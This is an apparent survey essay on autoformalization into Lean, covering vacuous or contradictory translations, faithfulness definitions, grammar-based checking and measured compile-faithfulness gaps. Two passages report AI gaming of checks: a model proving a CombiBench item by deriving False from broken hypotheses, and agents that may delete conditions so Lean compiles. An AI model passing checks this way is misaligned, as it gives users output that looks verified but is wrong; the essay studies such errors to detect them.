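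Refuting the translation of a true sentence is much more informative, and it can expose mistakes that people miss. In two cases, most of the human reviewers for *Beyond Compilation* accepted a translation that turned out to be false. One omits the condition a ≤ b and fails when b is smaller than a. The other requires a group to have the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, which is impossible because 0 has no multiplicative inverse.

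This reasoning holds only if the sentence is true exactly as written, and textbooks contain mistakes. Of the 227 statements in the study, Zhang and colleagues list nine that are false as their source prints them. Two concern products of topological spaces and fail if one space is empty and the other is not compact, because the product is then empty and therefore compact. A literal translation of such a statement is faithful, but a prover can refute it, so someone has to look at the counterexample and decide whether the translator or the textbook made the mistake.

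An undecided result usually reflects how hard the statement is and how long the prover searched. A faithful translation of an unsolved conjecture will remain undecided, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Even equivalence between two translations of the same textbook statement can be hard to prove. Zhang and colleagues tested a prover on 183 pairs of translations that their automatic judges had accepted. A human expert had also confirmed one translation in each pair. The prover showed that 113 pairs were equivalent and left 70 undecided. It succeeded on all 46 pairs with essentially the same wording in Lean, but on only 67 of the other 137. A failed proof is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in meaning when the translations differ more in form.

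### A condition that always holds

One of the textbook statements concerns logarithms of complex functions. Let g be an analytic function (differentiable in the complex sense) on a connected open region Z of the plane. A logarithm of g is an analytic function G with g(z) = e^(G(z)) everywhere on Z. The theorem is that g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and sends every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero.

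Without the second condition, a logarithm may not exist. For example, g(z) = z is never zero on the plane with zero removed, but it maps a circle around the missing point to itself, and that circle cannot shrink to a point without crossing zero. This function has no logarithm because the imaginary part of G would grow by 2π on each trip around the circle, so G would not return to its starting value.

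A language model with access to Lean's error messages translated the condition on loops as follows:

```
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

The code requires that for every point x of Z and every loop γ that starts and ends at x, some loop γ₀ at g(x) can shrink to the path that stays at g(x). That path itself qualifies as γ₀, so the condition always holds. The code should have applied g to γ and required the resulting loop to shrink, but it never uses γ after introducing it. Using γ correctly would not have been enough to fix the condition, because the code also places γ₀ in the whole complex plane, where every loop can shrink to a point.

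Since the condition always holds, the formal theorem amounts to "g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero". The function g(z) = z is a counterexample. A prover could refute the translation, but only by proving in Lean that this function has no logarithm.

Whether such a mistake makes a theorem false depends on where the empty condition appears. If the textbook had claimed only that a function with a logarithm satisfies both conditions, the Lean version would have been true, and the part about loops would have followed immediately. An empty condition in the conclusion weakens a theorem, so the theorem stays provable. But an empty hypothesis excludes nothing, so the theorem has to hold in more cases and may be false. An "exactly when" statement uses each condition as both a hypothesis and a conclusion, so an empty condition can make it false.

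### A convention that makes the statement false

Another textbook exercise is to prove that a non-empty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. According to the textbook, such a set is a matrix group. For any matrix A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, so their product, which is the identity, is in G too.

The Lean translation looks almost word for word the same. Its hypotheses are that if A and B are in G, then AB is in G, and that if A is in G, then A⁻¹ is in G. Its conclusion is that 1, Lean's notation for the identity matrix, is in G.

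The mistake comes from the definition of A⁻¹. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the declared type, but a *singular* matrix has no inverse. Mathlib therefore defines the inverse of every singular matrix as the zero matrix. Conventions like this are common because they let people write A⁻¹ without first proving that A has an inverse. Division by zero also returns 0.

Now let G contain only the zero matrix. G is non-empty, the product of the zero matrix with itself is zero, and by Mathlib's convention its inverse is also zero, so G meets every hypothesis. But if the matrices have at least one row, G does not contain the identity. The textbook proof fails at its last step because the product of A and A⁻¹ is zero rather than the identity.

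In ordinary mathematics, calling G a matrix group implies that all its members have inverses. The Lean version loses this information. Adding the hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible would restore it.

The mistake is easy to overlook. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness, and two language models used as judges gave it 10 and 6. A reader who knows matrices but not Mathlib has no reason to object to the formula. A prover run on the negation has a good chance of finding the problem, because the counterexample is small.

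### A convention that hides a missing object

A similar convention can leave the theorem true, in which case trying to prove it won't reveal the problem. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

In their example the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. So there is no smallest n without a solution, and the textbook has not defined r. Slightly shortened, their Lean version is:

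```
def NoSolution (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ x₁ x₂ : Nat, (x₁ : Int) + x₂ - n ≠ 0

noncomputable def least : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (least + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The function sInf returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so "least" is 0 and r is 1. The tactic *ring* proves algebraic identities that hold for all numbers, so it succeeds without using the definition of r.

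The theorem is true of Lean's r, so a prover that tries the negation will find no counterexample. But the English remark presupposes that the textbook has defined a number, and it has not. A translator can expose this problem by adding a separate theorem that the set is non-empty, which a prover would quickly refute in this case by setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always decide whether such a number exists for polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, even on a machine that could solve the halting problem. This limit applies to a translator that must correctly accept or reject every definition of this kind. A translator can avoid deciding every case by stating the existence claim separately and reporting when nobody has proved it.

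### Contradictory hypotheses

If the hypotheses of a theorem contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them. A mistranslation can cause such a contradiction. Candidate (d), for example, implies that everything is a student, which contradicts the premise "Rex is not a student."

No structure makes both premises true, so none makes them true together with the negation of a conclusion. A solver will therefore report that any conclusion follows, including "Ben owns a bicycle". Running the solver on the premises alone reveals the contradiction, but it does not prove a mistranslation, because the speaker may have said contradictory things.

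In Lean, the same principle means that a proof of False can be turned into a proof of any proposition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, the shortest distance after which the word repeats. An earlier version of the benchmark mistranslated the minimality condition so that no word could satisfy the hypotheses. A language model derived False from them and so proved the statement without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's makers have since corrected the statement.

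It is easy to make such a mistake, for example by requiring that no natural number below N is a period. Shifting any word by 0 steps leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period and no positive N can meet the requirement.

Several checks for contradictions of this kind take little compute. One is to replace the conclusion with False and run a prover. If the prover finds a proof, the hypotheses are contradictory. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 filter called hypothesis rejection, which discards translated statements with contradictory hypotheses.

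*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for statements that already have a proof. The check replaces the goal with an opaque proposition, about which Lean has no information, and tests whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof would work for any proposition, including False, so the hypotheses contradict each other unless the proof relies on sorry or a bad axiom.

The case that prompted this check was an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work. In the Lean version, a hypothesis about the completeness of a list of zeros contradicted another about their order. The translation had been judged faithful when an English back-translation of the Lean code was compared with the original, and someone noticed the contradiction only when reviewing the proof.

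The same system also tries very simple tactics on each statement, because if one of them proves a theorem that should be hard, the statement may have lost the theorem's content. This check produces false alarms when the original problem is easy. For example, a simple tactic may well prove a perfect translation of the exercise to show that (−1)a = −a in any ring. *Beyond LLM Judge* deliberately makes its checks strict, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer errors.

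None of these checks is likely to flag the theorem about logarithms. Its hypotheses are consistent, and because the theorem is false, no tactic can prove it. A prover would have to test the condition on loops separately, and could then show immediately that the condition always holds.

The check with an opaque goal can also miss a contradiction that the proof does not use. Trying to prove False from the hypotheses may find it, but a failed attempt does not show that the hypotheses are consistent. The easiest way to show that is to find an example that satisfies them all. In the matrix exercise, the set that contains only the identity matrix satisfies them, which rules out a contradiction but does not make the translated statement true.

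## What it is for a representation to be correct

To call a formula a correct representation of a sentence, we need a standard for when the two mean the same thing. The standard must exclude mistranslations but allow the many good ways of formalising one sentence. Definitions based on truth conditions or provable equivalence work fairly well for sentences about students and books, but they fail in mathematics because they count any theorem as a translation of any other.

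### Same truth conditions

On the simplest definition, a formula correctly represents a sentence in its context if the two have the same truth conditions, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Applying this definition requires a key to the formula's symbols, such as "Student(x) means that x is a student", because the names have no meaning in the logic. It also requires enough context to know which students the speaker has in mind and which reading of the sentence the speaker intends.

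The definition gives the right results for the candidate translations of "Every student read a book". Suppose Ana and Ben are the only students, and Ana read only *Emma* and Ben only *Dracula*. The sentence is true on the reading that allows different books, and so is candidate (a). Candidate (b) is false because Ana and Ben did not read the same book, (c) is false because no book read Ana, and (d) is false because *Emma* is not a student. The definition also accepts harmless variants of (a), such as a formula meaning "There is no student who did not read a book", which is true in the same circumstances.

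Mathematical statements are a problem for the definition because their truth does not depend on the circumstances. There would be infinitely many odd numbers and infinitely many primes whatever the world was like. Under the definition, each of these statements is therefore a correct translation of the other.

Philosophers know this problem from sentences about knowledge and belief. A pupil may know that there are infinitely many odd numbers without having heard of primes. If "there are infinitely many odd numbers" meant the same as "there are infinitely many primes", the pupil would know both. Philosophers call distinctions between statements that are true in the same circumstances *hyperintensional*. They also arise outside mathematics. "Every student read a book" has the same truth conditions as "Every student read a book, and it is either raining or not raining", but only the longer sentence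 mentions the weather.

One response is to compare how the sentences are built. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap proposed that two sentences have the same meaning only if they have the same structure and their corresponding parts are equivalent. By this test the two theorems differ in meaning, because 9 is odd but not prime. But so do "5 is greater than 3" and "3 is less than 5", which most translators would treat as interchangeable. Yiannis Moschovakis later identified the meaning of an expression with an algorithm for computing what it refers to. Philosophers have not agreed on a single account of synonymy.

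### Provable equivalence to an accepted reading

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, base their definition on proofs. Mathematicians can formalise one sentence in several equally good ways, so the definition does not rely on a single correct answer. For a sentence N, it assumes a probability distribution D over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. A candidate F is *ε-faithful* to N if, for a statement I drawn at random from D,

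Pr[ T ⊢ F ↔ I ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here T is the background theory, such as Lean with its library Mathlib, and "T ⊢" means "T proves". So F must be provably equivalent to a randomly chosen accepted formalisation with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose D gives (a) a weight of 70% and (b) a weight of 30%, and T contains only the rules of logic. Then (a) is 0.3-faithful, (b) is 0.7-faithful, and (c) and (d) are equivalent to neither reading. No formula can do better than 0.3, because none is equivalent to both readings. The number therefore reflects disagreement among readers as well as mistakes by the translator. If the context shows that the speaker meant (a), D must exclude (b).

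A more serious problem appears when T proves the statements themselves. To prove F ↔ I, one derives I from F and F from I. If T already has proofs of both, each derivation can ignore its assumption:

```
example (F I : Prop) (hF : F) (hI : I) : F ↔ I :=
  ⟨fun _ => hI, fun _ => hF⟩
```

Any two propositions that have been proved in Lean can also be proved equivalent, because the proof of each direction can ignore its assumption and use the existing proof of the other proposition. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", which are equivalent in Lean because Mathlib proves both. Any two refutable statements are equivalent for a similar reason.

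If T proves every accepted formalisation of a sentence, then every theorem of T is 0-faithful to that sentence. Provable equivalence therefore doesn't distinguish between theorems, although Mohammad and Sheikh describe it as strict about semantic content. It can also fail to distinguish statements with different meanings that a theory neither proves nor refutes. For example, standard set theory without the axiom of choice neither proves nor refutes that axiom, but it does prove that the axiom is equivalent to "every vector space has a basis", even though a translator who replaced one with the other would change what the sentence is about.

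The same happens with everyday sentences once the theory contains facts about the world. If the axioms include the facts that Ana and Ben are the only students and that both read *Emma*, then (a) and (b) both follow, so they are provably equivalent in the theory. Provable equivalence therefore preserves fewer differences in meaning as the theory gets stronger.

Mohammad and Sheikh also discuss differences that proofs cannot reveal, which they call convention drift. In their example, a translator turns "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" into a statement about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The example does not fit the description, because the monoid version is false and a prover could therefore distinguish the two statements. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the set {0, 1}, where the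 operation is taking the larger of two numbers. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. This is a homomorphism, and only 0 maps to 0, so the kernel is trivial. But 1 and 2 both map to 1, so the map is not injective.

### A finer relation between formal statements

Requiring identical text would be too strict. *ProofBridge* (2025), which presents a system for translating proofs into Lean, rejects that standard because it would count trivial differences in notation as errors. Lean's own notion of sameness, based on computing and unfolding definitions, is also too strict. Li and colleagues point out that it treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same, but not x + y = z and y + x = z.

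Their relation lies between these extremes. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of allowed steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

| Step | What it does | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | Replaces a part with a logically equivalent part built from the same basic formulas | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| Bridge rewriting | Applies an equation or an "exactly when" theorem from the library | x + y becomes y + x |
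| Change of variables | Fills in a variable, or adds an unused one | "P(n) for every n" becomes "P(5)" |
| Structural weakening | Makes the statement weaker by a simple logical move | "A and B" becomes "A" |

Changing variables and weakening can lose information, so the definition also requires a chain of steps back. No step lets a translator add a statement just because the library proves it. Li and colleagues define the permitted steps before any search begins, whereas other tests, such as BEq, restrict how a program may search for a proof of equivalence.

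They show that the relation without bridges is strictly finer than provable equivalence by comparing two statements:

- Every natural number is at least 0.
- Every natural number is at least 0, and every natural number equals itself.

Lean proves both statements, so they are provably equivalent. Without bridges, however, no chain leads from the shorter statement to the longer one. Such a chain would have to be valid whatever ≤ and = stood for, but if ≤ holds between any two numbers and = holds between none, the shorter statement is true and the longer one is false.

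The bridges depend on mathematical judgement. Li and colleagues assume that a good library's equations and biconditionals reflect which expressions mathematicians regard as similar in meaning. This is plausible for x + y = y + x, but some biconditionals are substantial discoveries. For example, an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Rewriting with that theorem turns a claim about squares into a claim about remainders. Li and colleagues accept that Mathlib does not fit their assumption everywhere, and their programs adjust for this. The relation also becomes coarser as the library gains theorems.

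Even a perfect relation of this kind only compares one formal statement with another. To apply it to an English sentence, someone must first supply a formal version they trust, and a candidate with the same mistake as the trusted version will pass. *ProofBridge* describes directly measuring agreement between an English theorem and a Lean theorem as an unsolved challenge.

### The extreme value theorem

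Mohammad and Sheikh use the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" to illustrate how hard it can be to say which translation is right. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A function attains its maximum on a set if its value at some point of the set is at least as large as its value at every other point. With the names changed, their three Lean versions are:

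```
theorem evt_full {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_literal {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
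```

The full version is a true theorem because it includes the hypothesis that K is non-empty, which is missing from the English. The literal version also lacks this hypothesis and is false. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, but it contains no point at which a function could attain a maximum.

The swapped version is trivially true. It requires only that for every point y there is some point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), and x can be y itself, so it doesn't need continuity or compactness. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval from 0 to 1, but the conclusion of the swapped version still holds there.

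The definition of ε-faithfulness gives odd results here. If D gives the full version a weight of 80% and the literal version 20%, the full version is 0.2-faithful. The swapped version and 2 + 2 = 4 are also theorems, so both are provably equivalent to the full version and equally faithful. The literal version is only 0.8-faithful, so it ranks below 2 + 2 = 4, which has nothing to do with maxima. Mohammad and Sheikh classify the swapped version as unfaithful, so their definition does not match their own judgement.

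Li and colleagues' relation does better, at least when the chains use no bridges. Such a chain from the swapped version to the full one would have to remain valid whatever "compact" meant. No such chain exists, because if "compact" also covered intervals without endpoints, the swapped version would still be true but the full version would be false.

Choosing between the full and literal versions is harder. Mohammad and Sheikh accept only the full version and say that the literal one omits a hypothesis, but the English sentence omits it too. The wording supports the literal version, since the sentence is about every compact set and the empty set is compact by the usual definition. However, mathematicians often leave out such conditions and expect readers to supply them, which supports the full version. If someone pointed out the empty set, the author would probably make a small correction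 to the wording, and nobody would conclude that the theorem was wrong.

Which version is correct depends on what the translation is for. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines formalisation relative to a *semantic equivalence criterion*, which specifies the aspects of meaning that a translation must preserve for the task at hand. A *validation criterion* is a computable approximation to the semantic equivalence criterion. A type check or a successful proof can serve as a validation criterion, but neither defines what the translation must preserve.

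The full version is the right one for a library of theorems, because nobody can prove the literal version. Someone proofreading a textbook needs the literal version, because its counterexample reveals the missing condition. A translator who adds "non-empty" without comment hides the omission. The full version is more useful for checking an argument that uses the theorem. If the argument applies the theorem to the set of solutions of an equation without showing that the equation has any, Lean will require the missing proof that the set is non-empty.

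The swapped version serves none of these purposes, but one translation can serve them all if the translator writes the full version and records "non-empty" as an addition to the English.

### When the context is missing

A trained reader can supply "non-empty" without seeing the rest of the book, but needs more of the text to fill other gaps. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six possible readings of the notation for the integral of f from a to b. On one reading, swapping a and b reverses the sign, so the integral of the constant function 1 from 1 to 0 is −1. On another, the integral is taken over the set of points from a up to b, which is empty if a is larger, so the same integral is 0. Definitions also depend on other definitions, so Min, He and colleagues, in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue for translating whole theories with all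 their dependencies.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a statement from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook that uses the symbol V without saying that V is a vector space or which numbers are its scalars. Axler specifies earlier in the book that the scalars can be either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet, a collection of textbook statements translated into Lean, allowed only the complex numbers in its translation of the statement. Experts who later revised the collection judged this translation unfaithful and changed it to cover both.

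Feng and colleagues built a test set in which annotators link phrases in the English to parts of the Lean code. Each link gets the label "faithful", "unfaithful" or "undecidable". A link is undecidable if reasonable interpretations lead to different verdicts and the material supplied does not settle which interpretation is right. The whole translation is unfaithful if any link is unfaithful, and undecidable if no link is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable.

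"Undecidable" here means that the part of the textbook at hand does not settle the question, though a few more pages may be enough to settle it. In logic, the word means that no algorithm can find the answer. That is not meant here, nor is a prover running out of time.

To test whether models notice missing context, Feng and colleagues withheld the context from 146 pairs of statements, which made 85 of them undecidable. For each of these, the annotators wrote an alternative context that reverses the original verdict on whether the sentence and the Lean code match. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra, recognised only 28.2% of the undecidable pairs. The models often gave a definite verdict that the material could not support. Because the annotators selected the undecidable pairs to test this ability, their share is not an estimate of how common they are in textbooks.

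### Why checking the formal object is not enough

These cases lead to a general argument about type checkers, solvers and proof assistants:

1. The verdict of such a checker depends only on the formal object: the expression, with its declarations, definitions and axioms, and possibly a proof.
2. Whether the expression is correct in meaning depends on how it relates to a sentence in a context.
3. The same expression can be correct for one sentence and incorrect for another.
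4. Therefore, no check of the formal object alone can certify that a translation is correct.

For example, candidate (c) is correct for the line from the children's story, "Every student was read by a book", but incorrect for the ordinary sentence "Every student read a book". The checker receives the same input for both, so it returns the same verdict. It therefore either certifies a mistranslation of the ordinary sentence or fails to certify a correct translation of the line from the story.

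The same reasoning applies to every expression, because each one misrepresents some sentence. A checker that never certified a mistranslation would therefore have to reject every expression. More computing time or a stronger prover would not help, since the checker lacks information about the sentence.

Checks can provide evidence about whether a translation is correct. A formula that fails a type check or contradicts itself is usually a bad translation. But how much evidence a check provides depends on facts about the sentences and the translator, such as how often people contradict themselves and which mistakes the model tends to make. The checker does not have those facts, but someone who does can use its result to judge how likely the formula is to be correct.

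The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt that bears on the second premise. He argued that incompatible ways of translating a whole language could fit everything its speakers do, with no further fact to settle which is right. If so, a representation is correct only relative to a chosen scheme of translation. The argument based on that premise still holds under any scheme that gives "read" and "was read by" different meanings.

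The most practical reply is to give the checker the sentence as well. The first premise then no longer applies, but the checker needs a way to work out what the sentence means.

### Letting a grammar do the translation

Montague held that there is no important theoretical difference between English and the formal languages of logic. In his approach, each grammatical rule for combining phrases has a matching rule for combining their meanings. The meaning of a whole phrase is then a fixed function of the meanings of its parts:

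meaning(combine(A, B)) = combine′(meaning(A), meaning(B))

Such a mapping, which preserves the way things are put together, is a *homomorphism*. If a program has a dictionary and a set of rules of this kind, it can compute a formula from the sentence and compare it with the one a language model wrote. Five dictionary entries are enough for the student sentence:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| every | λP. λQ. ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) |
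| a | λP. λQ. ∃y (P(y) ∧ Q(y)) |
| student | λx. Student(x) |
| book | λx. Book(x) |
| read | λq. λx. q(λy. Read(x, y)) |

The program combines neighbouring phrases by applying one meaning to the other:

```
a book           λQ. ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Q(y))
read a book      λx. ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))
every student    λQ. ∀x (Student(x) → Q(x))
whole sentence   ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
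```

The result is candidate (a). The system ccg2lambda works this way for a large part of English. It uses Combinatory Categorial Grammar, in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes running such a parser on text written by language models. This kind of grammar can assign a meaning to an unfinished sentence. For example, "John loves" has the category of a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right, and its meaning is λy. love(john, y). A parser could therefore follow the model's output word by word. Pareschi does not claim that language models use such a grammar internally.

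A successful comparison shows that the grammar assigns the formula to the sentence. Whether the formula is also correct depends on the dictionary. If the entry for "every" contained ∧ in place of →, the same derivation would produce (d), and the program would reject (a). If x and y were exchanged in the entry for "read", the derivation would produce (c). Each faulty entry has the same type as the correct one, so a type checker would accept both.

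A system like ccg2lambda uses templates to assign most words a meaning based on their category, so nobody writes those entries by hand. Pareschi's entry for "Aztec" adds the condition aztec(x) to the noun that follows. The same pattern applied to "former student" would yield former(x) ∧ student(x), which wrongly implies that a former student is a student. The category of "bank" also doesn't determine whether the word refers to a riverbank or a financial institution.

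The result also depends on the parser. In current systems, a neural network called a supertagger predicts the category of each word, including words it has not seen before. If it picks the wrong category, the program can derive a well-formed meaning for a structure that the sentence does not have.

Many sentences also have more than one correct analysis. Pareschi distinguishes harmless cases, in which different derivations produce the same formula, from genuine ambiguity in word category, attachment or quantifier scope. A genuinely ambiguous sentence has more than one formula, so a full grammar should return both (a) and (b) for the student sentence. Choosing between them again requires context.

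Pareschi also discusses an error that a grammar cannot detect. "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa" has a well-typed formula, although Zeus is a Greek god. Pareschi suggests looking up the claim about Zeus in a knowledge base, but this tests whether the sentence is true, not whether the translation is correct. The formula is a correct translation because it repeats the sentence's mistake. If a translator had changed "Aztec" to "Greek", the translation would have been incorrect, but the lookup would not have revealed an error.

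A grammar can still be easier to trust than a language model. Every part of its output comes from a particular dictionary entry or rule, so a person who has checked the entry for "every" does not have to check it again for each new sentence. This works best when writers use a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one analysis. In ordinary text, the parser has to choose among analyses and can choose wrongly.

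### Is resolving ambiguity harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate all mathematical text faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). Their proof builds on a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which a polynomial equation has no solution.

The proof relies on a result from research on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. For any program P, there is a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when P halts on input n. The textbook's number therefore exists exactly when P runs forever on some input. A machine that could solve the halting problem could test any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs, and even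 such a machine cannot decide the question for every polynomial.

They then add further conditions to the definitions, alternating between "for every" and "there is". Each alternation makes the existence question one level harder, so a translator that handled all such definitions would need to solve problems at every level of this hierarchy. This is what they mean when they say informally that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. More precisely, it is harder than any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy.

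The word "ambiguity" is partly misleading here, because the textbook's definition has only one reading. The open question is whether any number fits it. Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of descriptions provides a translation that does not depend on the answer. It takes the textbook's remark to mean that there is a least n for which the equation has no solution, and that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 for r = 1/(n + 1). If there is no such n, the translation is false, and according to Russell so is the original. A program can write this translation for every polynomial without solving any equations.

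Bastounis and colleagues reach their conclusion because they set a different requirement for a translator. It must always return either a faithful translation or a notice that the statement cannot be translated, and it must give that notice whenever the number does not exist. This fits the view, associated with the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that a statement about something that does not exist is neither true nor false. But it makes translation depend on solving the mathematical problem first, whereas human readers have to understand the definition before they can ask whether such a number exists.

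Even with this requirement, the theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a program that gives the right answer for every polynomial. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore leave infinitely many cases unanswered, since if only finitely many were missing, someone could add a list of their answers to the program. But those cases may be rare in the texts people want to translate. Solvers face a similar limit, yet they settle many of the formulas people give them.

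The theorem also does not explain the mistakes that translators make in practice. When a language model reverses the arguments of "read", or replaces the condition about loops with an empty one, the intended meaning is not hard to compute, since a trained reader can work it out from the text.

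## How often valid output is wrong

A type checker or prover cannot count a model's mistranslations, so researchers measure the error rate using human reviewers, other language models or hand-made answers. The rates they report range from a few per cent of the valid output to most of it. The rate depends largely on the model, the formal language, and whether the model could keep revising until a checker accepted its output.

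### The gap in Lean

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement. Their 227 statements, which include the ones about logarithms and matrix groups, come from four open-source university textbooks and cover algebra (97), topology (63), real analysis (48) and complex analysis (19). There was no answer key, because the books contain no Lean and a statement can have several good translations.

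Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each compared the English with the Lean code and graded the translation from 0 to 10. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. The *compile-faithfulness gap* is the percentage of statements with a compiling translation minus the percentage with an accepted one.

Seven of the eight systems had a single attempt at each statement. Two were general models, three were trained to translate statements, and two were trained mainly to write proofs. The eighth was an agent in which GPT-5.2 could call tools, including Lean, and revise its translation over up to 24 steps.

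| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap (points) | Rejected, as a share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 34% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 63% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 70% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 53% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 58% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 32% |
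| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 5% |

The last two columns rank the systems differently. Goedel-Prover's gap is half the agent's, but only because so few of its translations compile. The judges rejected 70% of its compiling translations, compared with 34% of the agent's. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to trust a translation that compiles.

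### Checking the judges against people

Judges can also misread a good translation, so Zhang and colleagues had people check both the acceptances and the rejections. An expert read a random sample of 70 of the agent's accepted translations and confirmed 67. Three other reviewers, working blind, read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 correct.

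People confirmed 23.8 of the 29.5 points in the agent's gap as translation errors. The other 5.7 came from judges rejecting good translations, and the judges also accepted a few bad ones. Allowing for both kinds of mistake, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30% of the agent's translations that compile are wrong.

In a third audit, the reviewers graded how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated 60 randomly chosen statements. One translation was missing. The automatic rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of the other 59. LeanScorer, an earlier scoring method based on a language model, agreed on 45.

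Human reviewers also make mistakes. On the Aristotle sample, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time, and Lean later showed that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three wrong translations across the audits. In one of these, the Lean version assumed HasSum, which for real numbers holds only if a series converges absolutely, but the textbook did not assume absolute convergence. The Lean theorem therefore does not apply to the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges, but not absolutely. Both model judges and two of the three reviewers missed the difference.

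No people audited the seven single-attempt systems. Instead, Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, examined each rejected translation and decided whether the translator, the judge or the textbook statement was at fault. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its decisions. On 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, this review flagged 47 of the 57 that most labellers considered wrong and 4 of the 12 that most considered correct. Lean showed that two of those four were in fact wrong.

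By this review, translation errors account for 78% to 100% of the gap for six of the seven systems. The exception is Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had only three rejections, one of them a real error. Many of the errors were crude, such as stating a theorem that is true by its form alone or replacing a condition with the placeholder "True".

### What compiler feedback does

GPT-5.2 wrote Lean code that compiled for 23.8% of the statements in one attempt and 87.2% as an agent. To find out which tools accounted for the improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations of three tools. One returned Lean's error messages, another let the model search the web and look up names in Mathlib, and the third supplied a first draft by Herald. The table gives the average effect of each tool in percentage points.

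| Tool | Compiled | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Search | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft by Herald | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Of the tools tested, Lean's messages most increased both the number of translations that compiled and the number the judges accepted, but nearly half of the extra compiling translations failed the judges' test. The effect is clearest when the messages are the only tool. The number of compiling translations rose from 54 to 203 and the number of accepted ones from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. The share of compiling translations that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%.

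Part of the explanation is that this agent's run ended as soon as Lean first reported a pass. The prompt told the model to check the meaning before finishing, but the program did not enforce that instruction. Suppose a draft of the theorem about logarithms uses a name that Mathlib does not contain for "a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero". Lean reports an unknown name. The model can look for the right definition, substitute a simpler condition that Mathlib does have, or delete the condition. All three edits can remove the error, and Lean's response does not show which one the model made.

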